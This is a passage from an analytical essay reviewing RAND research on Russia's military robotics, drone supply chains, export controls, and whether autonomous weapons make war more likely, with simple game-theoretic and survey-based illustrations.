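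Private business has helped too. The drone maker Zala, which has ties to Kalashnikov, sells civilian drones that inspect pipelines and look for fires. Bondar found signs that the AI in these drones also supports Zala's military drones, including the Lancet. A company can improve such software through thousands of inspection flights, without a large military research program.

Much of the software was also free. Russian developers build on American, French and Chinese open-weight models, AI systems that anyone can download and adapt. Marcinek and Han had thought Russia might steal what it needed. Export controls on chips cannot remove models that Russian engineers have already downloaded.

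The key findings of the 2023 report also omit Iran, mentioning only China as a possible partner. Iran supplied Russia with Shahed drones and the expertise it needed to make them at home.

Marcinek and Han were judging a plan to replace soldiers in many combat and support roles, and they thought it required a major advance in technology. Cheap flying drones required much less. Russia has not shown that it can build reliable unmanned tanks in large numbers, so their doubts about the full plan still stand.

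### The recommendations

Marcinek and Han recommend using immigration policy to weaken Russian robotics. Re: Russia understood this as advice to encourage more Russian engineers to leave, which is the only reading that fits the purpose. An engineer who takes a job in Warsaw can no longer work for a Russian arms maker, perhaps for decades. RAND's summary describes such policies as a way "to prevent brain drain," but taken literally, this would help Russia keep its engineers.

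The main difficulty is that emigration would slow research more than production, because mass production of drones does not depend chiefly on top scientists. Russia expects to need almost a million drone specialists by 2030, mostly operators and technicians. Another recommendation, to limit scientific cooperation with Russians in AI and robotics, could even reduce emigration, because researchers often find jobs abroad through such contacts.

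Marcinek and Han wanted stricter enforcement of export controls to limit "qualitatively new capabilities," not to halt all production. This included stopping China and countries in Southeast Asia from reselling controlled goods. A specialized computing module like the V2U's is harder to replace than a simple camera, so controls on advanced parts could matter even if Russia keeps producing cheap drones. The objection is that most of these parts are ordinary commercial electronics, sold in such huge quantities for civilian use that no government can track every chip.

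The leaks do not prove that sanctions cannot work, because enforcement has been light. According to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), since January 2025 the US Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, an average of less than $1 million each. Larger penalties might persuade manufacturers to check their distributors more carefully, but would have little effect on traders in countries that do not apply the sanctions.

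Marcinek and Han also want intelligence agencies to study how the Soviet Union obtained Western technology. Old methods such as front companies may well return, and agencies that know them can spot them sooner. But some of the current trade is legal where it takes place. Indian law lets firms export restricted electronics to Russia, and by 2024 India was reportedly the second-largest supplier of these goods, after China. Its shipments included servers with advanced Nvidia chips, some of which went through pharmaceutical companies. Intelligence agencies can help trace this trade, but stopping it takes diplomacy or sanctions on the firms. The United States has imposed some such sanctions.

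Their advice to share counter-drone technology has held up well because it does not depend on keeping parts out of Russia, but defenses go out of date. *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) reported that the Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to evade the cheap interceptors Ukraine relies on. A single transfer of equipment would soon lose its value, so allies would have to keep sharing data and new designs.

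### Rebuilding the army and relying on China

Robots will also have to compete with other plans for the Russian military. A 2024 report by Grisé, Marcinek and colleagues, quoted by the American think tank CEPA, found that Moscow had for now chosen "a model familiar to Russian military leaders," who had strongly criticized earlier reforms. The Institute for the Study of War expects a hybrid force through 2030 that combines the prewar structure with wartime adaptations and more precision weapons. If either assessment is right, Russia may add drones to a large conventional army and replace fewer soldiers than its theorists hoped.

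China will also influence the outcome. It is the stronger partner in technology, and it has repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, which Russia resists. Bondar therefore expects China to keep helping only as far as this suits its wider interests.

Marcinek and Han consider China mainly as a possible supplier and partner for Russia. Their advice on export controls is about keeping technology from Russia, and it doesn't indicate whether Marcinek supports the separate American controls on selling advanced chips to China.

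## Whether autonomous weapons make war more likely

A government that can fight with fewer soldiers may be more willing to start a war. In *Do Robots Lure Us to War?*, Marcinek concludes that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, but that the effect is marginal and not guaranteed.

RAND's summary of the dissertation refers only to "the author." The evidence that Marcinek wrote it is circumstantial. The dissertation closely matches the Center for Global Security Research's description of Marcinek's project at Livermore.

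### The framework and the model

Earlier research had suggested that unmanned weapons might affect leaders' readiness to use lethal force, but the effect remained unclear. Marcinek first developed a framework for what RAND calls the "decision space," roughly the options open to leaders and what makes each one attractive. The framework covers emerging technology in general, and Marcinek then applied it to autonomous weapons in a game-theoretic model in which major powers confront each other over a third country.

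New autonomous weapons could affect, for example, whether Russia decides to attack a small neighbor that the United States has promised to help, and whether the United States decides to intervene.

Marcinek found that better autonomous weapons could encourage an attack by improving the prospects of success, reducing the economic costs of war or increasing the political benefits of fighting. Each of these effects would give competitors of the United States a slightly stronger incentive to use force against a third country.

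A simplified example, which is not Marcinek's model, shows how these changes work. Suppose a state attacks if pV + B − C is above zero, where p is its chance of winning, V is the value of winning, B is the political benefit of fighting and C is the cost of the war. If p is 0.4, V is 100, B is 0 and C is 50, the result is −10 and the state does not attack. If robots raise p to 0.55, the result is +5 and the state attacks. Cutting C to 35 or raising B to 15 instead would also give +5.

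The same improvement would make no difference to a state that started at −60, because a marginal incentive matters only to a government already close to attacking.

Leaders also act on their estimate of p, which may be wrong. If robots lead them to believe that p is 0.55 when it is still 0.4, they will attack and, on average, end up 10 worse off than if they had kept the peace. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that air power failed against Iran even with AI. If that is right, an AI advantage can look bigger before a war than it turns out to be.

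The political benefits are harder to specify. A leader might become more popular by winning a war in which few of the country's soldiers die. Robots might also make it easier to begin a war without much public debate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Military Robotics Might Enable Conflict While Reducing Costs* (2019) points out that American law deliberately makes going to war difficult, since the president commands the armed forces but only Congress can declare war. A president who risks only machines may find it easier to act without Congress. This reduces a political obstacle rather than adding a benefit, but it affects the decision in the same way.

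### How the same weapons could deter an attack

Marcinek advises the United States to use technology to improve its chances of success and to lower its mobilization costs, meaning the cost of getting forces ready and into position. Both would make an American promise to defend a third country more credible.

To see why, suppose the attacker in the example has an 80% chance of winning if the United States stays out and a 20% chance if it intervenes, with V still 100 and C still 50. The attack is worth +30 without American intervention and −30 with it. If the attacker thinks there is a 45% chance of intervention, the attack is worth +3 on average, so it goes ahead. If cheaper mobilization raises that chance to 55%, the value falls to −3 and the attacker is better off at peace. Better American weapons can also deter the attack. If they cut the attacker's chance of beating American forces from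 20% to 10%, the attack is worth −1.5 even with a 45% chance of intervention.

Whether a new weapon encourages or deters an attack depends on who has it and what it does well. Cheap drones that destroy tanks at a border help the defender. Drones that find and destroy the defender's air defenses on the first night of an attack help the attacker, and many drones can do both jobs.

Marcinek's reason for preferring lower mobilization costs to lower economic costs of fighting is less obvious. If an intervention would cost the United States 20 to mobilize and 40 to fight, cutting either cost by 10 makes intervening more worthwhile by the same amount. One plausible reason is that a government has to pay for mobilization before it knows whether there will be a war, but pays for fighting only if deterrence fails. A government facing high mobilization costs may therefore be tempted to wait until it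 is too late.

Another possible reason is that cheap ways of fighting spread. If both sides buy similar robots, their military advantages may cancel out and return p to 0.4. But if the robots have also cut the attacker's costs to 35, the attack is still worth +5, so war has become more attractive even though neither side has gained an advantage over the other.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, suggests more specific goals than improving the prospects of success. It recommends that the American military look for uses of AI that take advantage of large numbers, deception, resilience to cyberattack and "mission command," the practice of letting subordinates decide how to carry out their orders.

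### The survey of Russian opinion

Marcinek also gave Russian respondents a scenario for a military intervention and found that robotic technology had no significant effect on their support for it. Moral arguments influenced support the most.

This weakens one version of the argument about political benefits. If Russians don't become more willing to support a war when robots take part, the Kremlin gains little popularity by using them. It could still benefit in other ways, such as by avoiding an unpopular draft. And if support depends on moral arguments, a government that controls television can make those arguments with or without robots, perhaps by claiming it must rescue a threatened minority.

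The survey found no significant effect, but it may have missed a small one, and RAND's summary does not give the sample size. Suppose 500 people read about an intervention with robots, another 500 read about one without them, and about half of each group supported it. The margin of error on the difference would be about 6 percentage points, so the survey would usually miss a real 3-point increase in support. An increase of that size might still matter to a leader who was close to attacking.

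Russians also have reasons to hide what they think. Chapkovski and Zakharov (2022), in *Do Russians want to punish fellow citizens who oppose the war*, write that the state threatened opponents of the war in Ukraine with huge fines and up to 15 years in prison, which makes the true level of support hard to establish. Chapkovski and Schaub, in *Polls say Russians support Putin's war, experiment says many hide real views*, tried to get around this with a list experiment. People in one group see a list of harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. A second group does the same with a list that adds a statement supporting the war. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% support the war, though no individual has revealed a view. Chapkovski and Schaub concluded that a significant share of Russians were probably hiding their opinions,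 at a time when several polls showed support of up to 80%.

Fear distorts a comparison between groups less than it distorts an ordinary poll. If it raises declared support equally among people who read about robots and people who don't, the difference between the groups stays the same. But some frightened respondents will declare support whatever they read. If a fifth of the sample does so, a true effect of 5 points will be measured as 4, which makes it harder to detect.

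Russian respondents do react to some weapons. *Russian Public Attitudes to the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2023) describes an experiment in which a representative sample of Russians read about a war with NATO in the Baltics that Russia was losing. They were significantly more averse to a limited nuclear strike than to a similar strike with conventional missiles. They disapproved of a demonstration nuclear explosion in an unpopulated area about as much as they disapproved of nuclear strikes in a more escalated version of the war. Survey experiments in Russia can therefore detect attitudes to weapons, although nuclear and conventional missiles differ far more than crewed and uncrewed tanks do.

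Marcinek's survey is useful partly because, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, existing experiments focus almost entirely on respondents in the United States. Those experiments also often describe attacks on terrorists, which may inflate approval. People can approve of a war and dislike the weapon, or the reverse, so support for autonomous weapons is a poor guide to support for an intervention that uses them.

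The main limitation is that the war was hypothetical. Robots would affect public opinion mainly by reducing soldiers' deaths over months or years. Respondents who read that robots will take part have not experienced that effect and may not think about casualties at all. The result is better evidence of how Russians would react to the announcement of a war than of how long they would tolerate it.

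### Cheaper wars and weaker signals

The political scientist Erik Gartzke reached a similar conclusion to Marcinek's with a different argument. *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019) starts with the puzzle of why wars happen when most end in a settlement that both sides would have been better off accepting before fighting. One reason is that both sides have an incentive to bluff, and neither knows how strong the other is or how much it is willing to suffer, which fighting gradually reveals.

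Machines let governments fight while risking fewer soldiers, so Gartzke expects governments to use force more often. But fighting with machines reveals less about how much a government cares about what it is fighting for. A government that sends 10,000 soldiers to defend a province shows that it cares about the province. If it sends robots, its opponent can't tell whether it would also risk its people. Gartzke therefore expects more frequent but less decisive conflicts, with some rivals using low-level force almost continuously and a risk that a minor skirmish will escalate.

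Gartzke also expects more attacks on civilians. An army that loses its robots can refuse to surrender and build more, so the winner has to threaten something the loser values more. With few soldiers on the battlefield, that probably means civilians. A weaker side without robots would also be tempted to attack civilians, because destroying its enemy's machines achieves little. To show how much human losses matter, Gartzke cites Somalia, where the deaths of 18 Americans led President Clinton to withdraw. The Second World War is a more troubling precedent. Britain and the United States entered it hoping that bombers would keep casualties down, but they bombed cities when precision bombing proved impractical.

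Gartzke acknowledges that no war without human combatants has ever taken place, so the argument relies on theory and analogy. Its conclusion about frequency is also less firm than it seems, because Gartzke argues at one point that automation will mainly change where conflicts happen. Some weak states will give in without a fight, while strong ones will use force in places they once thought too unimportant to risk soldiers for. Robots could also patrol conquered territory more cheaply than soldiers, which might make occupation attractive again. For a small country next to a large one, these effects may matter more than the worldwide number of wars.

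The problem of weak signals also affects Marcinek's advice on deterrence. If the United States can mobilize with little sacrifice, its forces are more likely to arrive, but their arrival shows less about its willingness to keep fighting. Unlike a warehouse of drones, an American brigade stationed in Estonia would put American lives at risk from the first day of an invasion.

Improving the prospects of success partly solves this problem, because an attacker that expects American machines to stop its invasion outright has little reason to wonder how many casualties the United States would accept. Marcinek's advice is therefore more convincing where the defender can win quickly than where the war would become a test of endurance.

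### Whether clashes between machines escalate

Robots could cause more clashes but fewer wars if governments react calmly to losing a machine, and some evidence suggests that they do. MIT Political Science's *A new world of warcraft* describes a simulation, designed by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, in which military officers responded to an attack or to the shootdown of a drone. According to The Forge's *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation*, his findings suggest that losing a drone tends to provoke milder retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft or vehicle.

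Other researchers disagree. The Forge cites a CNA report that describes automated systems as likely to cause escalation, but notes that the report is largely conceptual and has no empirical cases. Lin-Greenberg's evidence is more direct, though officers in a simulation don't face an angry public or a president who wants to look strong.

Lin-Greenberg's finding that drones reduce retaliation is compatible with Gartzke's fear that they will lead to more war, as an example with invented numbers shows. If two rivals have 10 clashes a year and each has a 2% chance of leading to war, they can expect 0.2 wars a year. Suppose drones triple the number of clashes to 30. If the chance of escalation falls to 0.5%, the expected number of wars drops to 0.15 a year, but if it falls only to 1%, the number rises to 0.3. Nobody has reliable figures for either the number of clashes or the chance of escalation.

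RAND researchers had identified this gap before Marcinek finished the dissertation. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) recommended more work on deterrence theory and on how new systems could escalate a conflict. They also suggested studying past cases in which autonomous systems attacked friendly forces or civilians by mistake.

### Six ways AI could lead to war

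RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl P. Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak later took a broader view in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They concluded that AI probably won't cause the next big war. RAND's summary of the article describes the six ways it could.

Two of the pathways closely resemble Marcinek's mechanisms. AI could give a state a military or economic advantage that makes aggression look promising, or it could reduce the human and material losses of war. In another pathway, AI causes economic and social upheaval at home, and leaders attack another country to distract from it. That distraction is a political benefit of fighting, but it has little to do with battlefield robots.

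Preventive war is a bigger problem for Marcinek's recommendations. A state that expects a rival to gain a large advantage may attack before that happens. If the United States follows Marcinek's advice and steadily improves its weapons, a competitor might conclude that its chances of winning will never be better than they are now. The danger is greatest while the new weapons are on order but not yet in service.

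The remaining pathways do not depend on a deliberate choice to start a war. An AI system could take military action by accident, or an AI adviser could give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice. A formula such as pV + B − C cannot represent an accident, because nobody decides to attack.

A chatbot may already have given the military bad advice. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, reported that the American military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East in spring 2026 after a chatbot misidentified materials on board. A source told CNN that the incident "almost started a war," though that is one source's judgment. The case still shows that software can bring two major powers closer to a clash without controlling any weapons.

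Burdette and colleagues nevertheless think it unlikely that any of the six would directly trigger a major war. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements add further protection. Human oversight looks the most vulnerable of these. *Economist предупредил о риске войн, которые люди не успеют остановить* (2026), from the Russian news outlet RBC, reports The Economist's warning that robotic systems may act faster than people can judge the consequences, so a clash between two armies using AI could escalate out of control.

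The article does not contradict Marcinek. If autonomous weapons raised the yearly chance of a major war from 1% to 1.2%, war would be more likely but still unlikely. The two works also consider different dangers. Nuclear deterrence gives Russia and the United States strong reasons not to attack each other, but it protects a country such as Georgia much less, because Georgia has no nuclear weapons and no ally bound by treaty to defend it.
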